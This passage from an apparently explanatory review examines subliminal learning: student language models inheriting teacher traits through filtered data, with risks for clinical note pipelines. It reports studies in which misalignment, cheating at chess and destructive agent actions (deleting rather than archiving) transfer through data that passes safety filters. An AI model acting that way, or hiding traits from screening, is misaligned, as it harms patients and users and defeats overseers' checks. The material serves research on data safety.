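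| MIMIC notes rewritten whole | 3 to 10% of claims | 19 to 41% of original facts |
| MIMIC notes rewritten in chunks | 6 to 13% of claims | 21 to 22% of original facts |

The error rate is much higher per note than per sentence. If 1.47% of sentences contain something invented and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has a 1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 26% chance of containing at least one. This figure is not comparable to the 25% at which OpenAI's health models became misaligned, because OpenAI's wrong answers were written to mislead, whereas a note with one invented sentence would still have 19 with nothing invented. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the inventions as significant, which is about 0.65% of all sentences.

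Measured hallucination rates also depend on how a study defines hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that studies reporting rates of 15 to 35% typically did not allow for clinical inference. Under that rule, a note that says "suspected heart attack" could count as wrong if nobody used those words during the visit, even when the symptoms justify the suspicion.

Most of the errors found so far look like slips. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, the most common error was misreading the clinical context, and others included confusing dates and reporting a blood pressure as a breathing rate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 visits by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on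 average.

These rates don't apply to invented patients, because there is no real visit to compare the note with. A validator like the one Poulett and colleagues use can check consistency, but expert review is needed to judge whether the medical content is correct, because an unsuitable drug or a wrong triage level could be consistent with the rest of the record.

### Whether notes act like advice

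The medical experiments above trained models on answers to users' questions, whereas a clinical note mainly records what happened to a patient. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar difference in prompts, without training. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it a range of broader questions. Misaligned replies were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers than when it presented the same text as documents. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

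Prompting the model to continue in the style of the documents removed the protection and raised the rate to 68% for the financial advice. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations.

Fine-tuning is more like the instruction to continue, because it trains the student to produce the output y from the input x. The errors the student learns to produce therefore depend on its task. If a triage model reads Robert Hale's note and gives a level, the note is x and the level is y. If the level is wrong, the student learns to repeat it, but it doesn't learn to write the mistakes in the note. If the student writes discharge instructions, y is advice to a patient, and wrong instructions would closely resemble OpenAI's training data. A student that writes notes falls between these cases, since a note usually includes a treatment plan.

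Accidental errors may also do less harm than deliberately wrong answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human work, including incorrect mathematics solutions and insecure code from public projects. Among the models whose answers stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. None of this material was medical, but a generator that confuses two measurements makes a similar kind of mistake.

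A typical set of generated notes, with mostly correct treatment and scattered errors, is therefore unlikely to make a student broadly misaligned. This is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a student on such notes. The risk is probably higher when the generator makes the same error every time. If it always plays down chest pain in women, for example, the dataset contains no correct answers on that subject to counteract the wrong ones, much like Epifano's data after deletion. Automated screening may not catch the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Some traits can also reach a student through records that contain no visible errors.

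## How traits pass through data that do not mention them

Suppose a developer deletes every reassuring sentence from the 20,000 chest-pain notes, including the last line of Robert Hale's. A student trained on the remaining text might still become more reassuring if it started from the same model as the generator. This case is invented, but researchers have shown the same effect with simpler traits. They use the term subliminal learning for a student acquiring a trait of its teacher through data unrelated to that trait.

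Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They published the full study in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

### The owl experiment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The team instructs GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time. This is the teacher.
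2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards every answer that is not a plain list of numbers in the requested format. The team keeps a random 10,000 of the rest.
4. The team fine-tunes a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.

The team then asked the student for its favourite animal, wording the question 50 ways. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The results were similar for four other animals and five kinds of tree.

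Two controls show that the teacher's trait caused the change. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction did not show the same shift. Students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals named the target animal no more often than before, and often less. Training on numbers slightly reduced general ability, with one student losing four percentage points on a broad knowledge test, but this is too little to explain a fivefold rise in how often students named owls.

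Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate number lists. They removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions. The original GPT-4.1 gave none, and students of two aligned teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

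In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The filter removed wrong answers and any solution that GPT-4.1 judged to show signs of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder. Students of the well-behaved teachers again stayed below 1%.

The mathematics experiment is closer to clinical notes than the experiment with lists of numbers, because its solutions contain ordinary language, but this also makes it much harder to be sure that the remaining data were free of clues. The filter discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the two control teachers, so a few revealing ones may have slipped through.

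### Checks for a hidden message

Cloud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the trait passed through references to owls that the filter missed. The number lists used only 16 different characters, all digits, spaces or punctuation. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance.

"Subliminal Learning" also tested putting the training examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. Fine-tuning changed the model's preferences, but prompting did not, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. If the examples had contained a clue that the model could read, prompting should have had some effect.

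The order of the numbers matters too, because shuffling them greatly weakened the effect. Lists that changed one model generally did nothing to a different one. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but according to an OpenAI developer they started from the same weights. If the lists contained a reference to owls, any capable model should be able to read it, so this pattern suggests that the signal depends on the weights of a particular model.

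Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether a teacher model's numbers carry a trait through real associations, such as cats having nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on real associations, the noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental connections inside the model therefore seem to carry much of the signal, and the student can pick it up because it shares them.

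### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Some algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount d. Let J be the sensitivity of the output to the weights, meaning how much each output changes when each weight changes by one unit. On any given prompt, the teacher's output has changed by approximately

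f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jd.

The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)‖².

The gradient of this loss at θ₀ is Jᵀ(f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + d)), or about −JᵀJd. Training moves the student's weights against the gradient, so they move along JᵀJd.

The inner product of two directions (multiply matching entries and add the results) is positive if they are less than 90 degrees apart. For the student's direction and the teacher's, it is

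d · JᵀJd = (Jd) · (Jd) = ‖Jd‖².

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompt was about.

For example, a model with two weights and one output might have J = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1). The teacher's output then changes by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and the student moves along 1 × (1, 2) = (1, 2). The inner product of this direction with d is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which matches the formula's value of 1².

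The student in this example matches the teacher's output without copying the teacher's weights. It raises the second weight, which the teacher lowered, and its weights move in a direction about 82 degrees from the teacher's. Suppose the trait's strength is 3w₁ − w₂, so that d is the direction that increases it fastest. The teacher's trait has risen by 10. When the student's output matches the teacher's, its weights have moved by (0.2, 0.4), so its trait has risen by only 0.2, or 2% as much.

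More varied prompts can close this gap. If a second prompt has a sensitivity of (1, 0), the teacher's output on that prompt has changed by 3. The only weight change that matches both outputs is the teacher's own, (3, −1), even if neither prompt is related to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers the usual loss for language models. If the teacher took one small training step that reduced some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls, then a small training step to imitate the teacher reduces the same loss for the student, unless the two steps are exactly at right angles, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

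The proof assumes that the two models start from the same weights, that the steps are small enough for J to stay nearly constant, and that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs. The experiments meet only the first condition. Their students took many steps and trained only on sampled tokens that had been filtered. The owl teacher's weights had not changed, because its trait came from an instruction, but teachers fine-tuned to have a preference gave similar results. The theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

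The guarantee fails when the student has a different base model. Most of the difference between the two outputs then comes from the base models, so the student mainly learns to imitate the teacher's base model. The part of the student's movement that comes from the trait is J_SᵀJ_T d, where J_S and J_T are the sensitivities of student and teacher. The inner product of this part with d is no longer a square, so it can be negative. If J_S is (−1, 1) in the example above, the student moves along (−1, 1), whose inner product with d is −4, and the trait becomes weaker.

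Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student on images of random noise to match only some extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. The student still learned to recognise digits when it started from the teacher's initial weights. A student with different initial weights reached about 37% accuracy if it first learned to imitate the teacher's initial outputs. Developers often train one model to imitate another, so two models with different origins might become similar enough for some transfer.

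### Divergence tokens

The algebra assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, but a dataset of notes or numbers contains only the tokens that the teacher produced. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer of traits through such data to divergence tokens, the rare positions in a text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

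Suppose at some point in a list, the original model gives 4 a probability of 31% and 7 a probability of 30%, and the instruction about owls reverses them. The choice of 7 looks ordinary, but it is slightly more likely to come from a teacher that loves owls. The same could happen in a clinical note with the choice between "reports" and "describes". When Schrodi and colleagues excluded such divergence tokens from the student's training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that training a single early layer of the student was enough for the trait to transfer.

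*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports this by measuring how unevenly the signal is spread. It compares each token's probability under instructions that produce a trait with its probability under neutral instructions. Five tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference in a sequence across 7,288 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and 71% across 7,404 sequences from a malicious teacher.

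Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning to write 7 should make a model name owls. One proposal was that certain numbers are entangled with "owl", so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled tokens.

### Steering vectors

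Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a fuller explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. They calculated one for the teacher by averaging the difference that its instruction made to the activations h over many prompts x:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)].

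They then tested whether this vector carries the trait. When they kept the instruction about cats but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, students trained on the teacher's numbers no longer picked up the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, students did pick it up. After training, the student's average activations had shifted in a direction similar to v_teacher. Adding this shift to the original model made it prefer cats, and subtracting it from the student's activations removed more than half of the preference.

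According to this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats when the subject is animals, and it also slightly changes unrelated outputs, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes references to cats but leaves these other changes. A student with the same weights can reproduce them most easily by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. A different model would need some other adjustment to produce the same numbers, and there is no reason to expect that adjustment to involve cats.

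The account also helps explain why so much data is needed. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher a known steering vector and measured how well the student recovered it. The first training step pointed in almost the same direction whether the student saw full probabilities or only sampled tokens, but in both cases it was poorly aligned with the vector. The student has to infer the vector from many small, noisy effects. As a rough comparison, a teacher that picks a certain number 31% of the time instead of 30% will produce about 100 extra examples in 10,000 draws, while chance alone typically shifts the count by about 46.

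Other experiments suggest that a single vector doesn't fully explain how traits pass to students. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated the vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher's trait came from an instruction. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the teacher's own instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe used prompts that asked the model to describe an animal. However, Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on data from an instructed teacher, and this failed.

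In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to reduce to one direction. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A model steered with the best steering vector they found reached 48.8%. On strings with more matching letters than any in the teacher's training, the student still got 11.1% right, while the steered model got none right.

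The same team also transferred a conditional habit from a teacher model that answered in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time for women's names and never for men's. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These results came mostly from training on the teacher's probabilities, which gives the student more information than text alone. They suggest that a clinical generator's habit of reassuring women more than men could also transfer, though the experiment with names and French does not establish this.

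### Traits that fail to transfer or change on the way

Subliminal learning is much less consistent across animals than the owl result suggests. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues saw large effects for a few animals, including cats and penguins, and weak or negative effects for most others. Blank and colleagues could partly predict which animal preferences would transfer. When adding an animal's steering vector to the original model didn't change its preferences, as with rabbits and frogs, training on numbers didn't change them either.

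Yet when Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training settings in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, preferences for rabbits and frogs did transfer strongly in the same model. Results for Llama 3.1 8B differ even more. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found almost no transfer in this model, but Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples, tuned the settings, and produced students that named the target animal almost 100% of the time. A failed attempt to transfer a trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait can't transfer.

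The student can also end up with a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". Someone who tested only for emerald would underestimate the change.

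A teacher model sometimes passes on a topic but not its attitude towards that topic. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39% of answers, close to the 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and far above the original model's 8%. Attitude did matter for owls and the colour crimson, which students of hostile teachers rarely named as a favourite. So even a developer who knows a teacher's tendencies can't be sure how its student will behave.

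### Other model families and changed prompts

Traits pass between model families weakly, if at all, when the data are numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. The Llama model had not named a cat in any of 1,000 answers before training, so the effect is probably real, though each setting had only one run. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, which belongs to another family. Ordinary prose can carry some traits between families more easily, perhaps because its meaning faintly reflects them.

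The effect also depends on the prompt. Schrodi and colleagues report that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppress it. Nief and colleagues tested the role of the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before each conversation. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual one.

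Nief and colleagues traced this to particular words. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when they activated the fine-tuned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it largely disappeared when they activated the changes everywhere except at that word. The student apparently learned to associate the trait with text that appeared in both training and testing.

This makes the effect fragile in a laboratory, where the student model trains on numbers and then answers questions about animals. That fragility is less reassuring for a hospital, which would normally keep the instructions and note format used in training.

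### The LoRA objection

The most direct challenge comes from the title of Nief and colleagues' paper, which calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains all 16 million.

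Nief and colleagues trained students of Qwen2.5-7B at different ranks on 10,000 number sequences. The table shows how often, in percent, the students named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
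| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

For each animal, the effect was strongest at a middle rank and had nearly or entirely disappeared by rank 512. It was also absent after full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a restricted kind of training and is an unstable way for traits to spread.

Their experiments used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern with that rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Transfer had been weak at low ranks in the earlier experiment because the training steps were too small.

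Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference, but it needed far more data. After training on 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, the cat preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. In a similar test with a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the owl 86% of the time. New examples helped more than repeated ones at high ranks, where training 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences had less effect than training twice on 25,800 different ones. Chen and colleagues found, however, that new answers to old prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts.

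Feng and colleagues think that LoRA matters because it favours simple solutions. A student with many adjustable weights can memorise 10,000 lists one by one, while a restricted student has to find something they have in common, and the teacher's preference is a simple common cause. Other restrictions had the same effect. At rank 128, a student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat, but it did so 78% of the time when a penalty kept its weight changes small. Keeping a student close to its original weights can therefore help a trait pass through, though developers might expect it to make the student safer.

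The word "artifact" is too strong, because the image classifier learned subliminally without LoRA, the theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, and Feng and colleagues produced the effect in language models without it. The theorem guarantees only the direction of the effect, which can be too small to notice, as in the example where the student gained 2% of the trait. Nief and colleagues do show that transfer depends heavily on rank, data and prompt, which weakens any claim that a student will generally inherit its teacher's traits. The original GPT results don't settle how common the effect is under full fine-tuning, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works and it may well use LoRA.

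Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, since commercial fine-tuning services often use it, as Nief and colleagues point out. But the highest figures from Feng and colleagues are close to a worst case, because they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the model best predicts text it has not seen. When Feng and colleagues did this, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to low-rank students, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

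The same dataset can thus pass a trait to one developer's model but not to another's. A team that publishes synthetic records might train a student on them, find nothing unusual and describe the data as safe. Another team could then train the same base model at a lower rank, or combine the records with hundreds of thousands more from the same generator, and find that its student picks up the trait.

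## Which clinical pipelines are exposed to hidden transfer

A student can inherit a hidden trait only if the generator has it and the student's base model does not. If a hospital has an unmodified Llama model write notes and then fine-tunes the same model on them, the student has little to pick up because it already has the generator's tendencies. The risk arises when someone has changed the generator, for instance by fine-tuning it on other data or by instructing it to be warm with patients. The two models also generally need the same starting weights, as the theorem about small training steps assumes. Finally, the student has to be trained to produce the generator's output, rather than only read it as input.

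### Faithful paraphrases

The experiment closest to clinical practice is in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026), which tested whether a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through ordinary English when the meaning of every sentence is fixed in advance. Both models were GPT-4.1 nano. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and the teacher, instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times.

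Another model then scored the faithfulness of each paraphrase from 0 to 1. The team discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word linked to the animal. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining sentence-paraphrase pairs. They trained a control student on paraphrases from a teacher that had no special instruction.

In a harder version of the experiment, the teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences that attacked dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the student named the animal as its favourite than the control student did.

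| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The hostile sentences made almost no difference to the result. The control student, trained on paraphrases of the same attacks, named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, close to the original model's 31.8%, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. Softened attacks are also an unlikely explanation. The team used a second model to look for them, inspected what it flagged, and found weakened or reversed criticism in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases. But no person checked faithfulness across the whole dataset, so small differences in meaning could remain. The weak results for three of the five animals also make it hard to predict whether a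 particular clinical trait would transfer.

The nearest clinical equivalent is the rewriting of real notes, as in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. Hidden transfer is less likely there because the rewriting models were asked only for good professional English, with no instruction to favour anything. The student models were also trained to predict deaths, readmissions and codes, so they took the generator's wording as input but did not learn to produce it. A student trained to write notes from the same rewrites would be much closer to Gisler's student.

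The rewrites were also far less faithful, and Gisler's filter would presumably have rejected many of them. If a generator tends to reassure, that tendency could be visible in the facts it leaves out. Gisler and colleagues similarly note that they needed strict filtering to separate wording from content, and that a realistic pipeline would probably transmit traits in more obvious ways.

### Answers to medical questions

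Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used text closer to medicine in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had this teacher model answer 30 factual medical questions, such as one about the symptoms of pneumonia, until they had 10,000 answers without the word "cat" or "cats". A student model trained on these answers named the cat as its favourite animal 34.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the original model. Students trained on number lists from the same teacher did so 90.8% of the time.

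This is weaker evidence than the paraphrase experiment. The team instructed the teacher to fill its answers with its love of cats, and the filter would have let through "kitten" or "purring". The team also didn't train a control student on medical answers from an ordinary teacher. The difference between medical answers and numbers is hard to interpret too, because a dataset built from 30 questions is repetitive whatever the subject.

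Li and colleagues explain the difference by how far the training prompts and the test prompts depend on the same weights. Let J_train and J_test be the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights on each kind of prompt, and let d again be the change that gave the teacher its trait. One training step changes the student's output on a test prompt in proportion to

J_test J_trainᵀ J_train d.

The product J_test J_trainᵀ measures the overlap between training and test prompts. In the earlier model with two weights, J_train = (1, 2), d = (3, −1) and the student's weights move by (0.2, 0.4). On a test prompt with a sensitivity of (2, −1), the overlap is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the student's output doesn't change, although the teacher's changes by 7. On a test prompt with a sensitivity of (1, 1), the overlap is 3, and the student's output changes by 0.6, compared with 2 for the teacher.

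Questions about pneumonia probably overlap little with questions about favourite animals. A clinical trait would appear in answers to clinical prompts, which should overlap more with clinical training data. Li's theory therefore implies that the rate of 34.3% is not an upper limit for medicine, but nobody has measured this.

### Other kinds of trait

Hidden transfer can affect multiple-choice answers as well as favourite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested this with teachers given a preference for one answer letter, and found transfer in seven of eight models, with shifts from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. A triage model that chooses a level from 1 to 5 makes a similar choice. A shift of 10 points towards level 3 could leave urgent patients waiting, while a shift of 0.2 points would be hard to notice.

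Labels, like text, can carry a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model that preferred certain images produced numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student model with the same base acquired part of the preference. More labels could increase the effect. A team that uses a model to label real scans and then trains a copy of that model on the labels could therefore pass on a trait without using any synthetic images.

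A tendency to take certain actions can transfer too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts instead of archiving or suspending them. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, and a filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar.

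Students trained on the remaining plans then handled ambiguous cases in a simulated system where their actions took effect. They permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions on the same tasks. A hospital agent with permission to cancel orders or close referrals might acquire a similar habit.

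The size of this effect is very uncertain. In a simpler test, where the agent only had to state its plan, three training runs produced destructive choices in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of cases. The filter may also have helped transmit the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of tasks left in the data could have carried information about the habit.

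A teacher model may be less likely to pass on a habit that depends on the patient. For example, a tendency to reassure patients in general might transfer more easily than a tendency to reassure women in particular. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only if a certain phrase was present, its students didn't inherit the rule, though the teacher may have learned it too weakly to pass it on. But Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a teacher's habit of answering in French when a question contained a woman's name.

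### Ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a trait lasts when each student model becomes the teacher for the next. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. They had each copy write lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model. They repeated this process for ten generations.

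When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls every time. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers. The trait weakened over the generations, with most of the drop between the teachers and their first students. The loss of rare findings, by contrast, grows when models train repeatedly on model output.

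The team also measured how far each student's activations had moved in the direction of the teachers'. This measure fell more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−0.11) for generation k, so doubling the number of generations reduces it by about 7%. On this formula, the hundredth generation would still have 45% of the teacher's shift, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the ten generations measured.

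These chains are not typical. The team chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. Eight teachers had all learned to name the owl every time, but their share of usable number lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A chain that began with a teacher near the bottom of this range passed nothing on. All the students had the same base model and trained with a form of LoRA, and the effect may partly depend on that restricted method.

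### Transfer between model families

Traits pass most reliably between models with the same origin. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Jürß and Liò describe an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues had biased teacher models give short answers to open-ended questions. Student models from other families acquired the bias even after filters had removed every explicit reference to it.

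The explanation is probably different from the one for number lists. Jürß and Liò found that such a dataset as a whole leans towards words related to the bias. For example, answers from a GPT-4.1 teacher biased towards the United Kingdom were closest in meaning to words such as "telly" and "bloke". No single answer reveals the bias, but a student trained on thousands of them can learn the general tendency, even without the teacher's weights. Number lists have almost no meaning, which would explain why they seldom work between families.

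Alex Cloud, the first author of the owl experiment, told VentureBeat that using different base models for teacher and student might be enough to prevent the effect. This is good advice against signals that depend on particular weights, but it protects less against faint traces of meaning in the text. Invented clinical notes have plenty of room for such traces because the generator determines the patient's history, the plan and the tone.

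### Four clinical pipelines

The table shows how these findings apply to four common ways of training a clinical model. A "hidden trait" here is a trait that no reader could find in the records.

| Pipeline | Is the base model shared? | Can the student express a hidden trait? | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated notes train a small classifier of another architecture | No | Barely, because it outputs only a category or score | Stereotyped patients, missing rare cases, wrong labels, reliance on the generator's style |
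| A proprietary model's output trains an open model of another family | Usually not, but vendors may not disclose a model's origin | Yes if it writes text, barely if it only extracts data | The same, plus faint traces of meaning and wrong advice |
| A model trains on its own family's output | Yes for copies of one model, uncertain for different sizes | Yes if it writes text or chooses actions | Mistakes that both models make, so neither corrects them |
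| AI-drafted hospital notes train the vendor's next model | Unknown to outsiders, likely if the vendor keeps the same base | Yes, because it writes notes | Uncorrected errors and omissions, gradual loss of detail, AI text that nobody has marked |

Hidden transfer is a minor concern for small classifiers. A model that detects suicidal behaviour in short notes can't reassure anyone; at most, its scores could be too low. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* describes one such system, whose developers were right to worry more about visible problems, including cultural and diagnostic stereotypes. Visible faults also matter more in software that removes names from records. *Measuring the gap* lists invented content and boundary errors among the faults of generated training text for this software. A boundary error marks the wrong start or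 end of a name, so a tool trained on it might leave half a surname in a note. A small classifier is more exposed to hidden transfer if its developer builds it by adding an output layer to a copy of the generator, because the two then share a base model.

Two projects trained a model on text from a different model family, though both used open-weight generators. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* used letters from Qwen3-235B to train MedGemma, and Frydman-Gani and colleagues used sentences from Llama 3 70B to train a Mistral model. Both students extract facts or concepts from text, so they have little opportunity to express a habit of reassurance. A student trained the same way to write a hospital's discharge advice could express far more of what it had learned. Choosing an open model from a different family than the proprietary generator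 also does not guarantee protection if the open model has already trained heavily on the generator's answers, because Cloud and colleagues count "behaviourally matched" base models among those that allow transfer.

Training within a family carries the highest risk, but a family can include models with different weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. Woo and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.1 70B to train smaller Llama models. Dang's results suggest that some transfer between sizes is possible. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student of the 8-billion-parameter teacher destroyed something in 40.9% of episodes, compared with 25.0% for the original small model, but the team had no control student of that size. A hospital would be most exposed if it fine-tuned one copy of a model to write notes in a comforting style, then trained another copy on those notes to advise patients.

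The vendor's pipeline is the hardest to assess. In a perspective quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), Nargessi and colleagues warn that AI-written and human text are becoming mixed in health records, and they review ways to keep them traceable. If a company trains its next scribe on signed notes that its current scribe drafted, then, judging by the Davis pilot, most of the current scribe's wording would survive the physicians' edits and enter the next scribe's training data. If the company also trains each new scribe from the same base model, the process begins to resemble Vo's chain.

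The archive differs from the data in subliminal learning experiments in important ways, however. Each note describes a real visit, physicians have edited many of the drafts, and people or other companies' tools wrote some of the notes. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed subliminal learning. A scribe that tends to reassure patients would also put reassuring sentences in its notes, and the next model would learn the habit from those sentences. Hidden transfer adds a separate problem only if the company removes them and assumes that this also removes the habit.

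### The missing experiment

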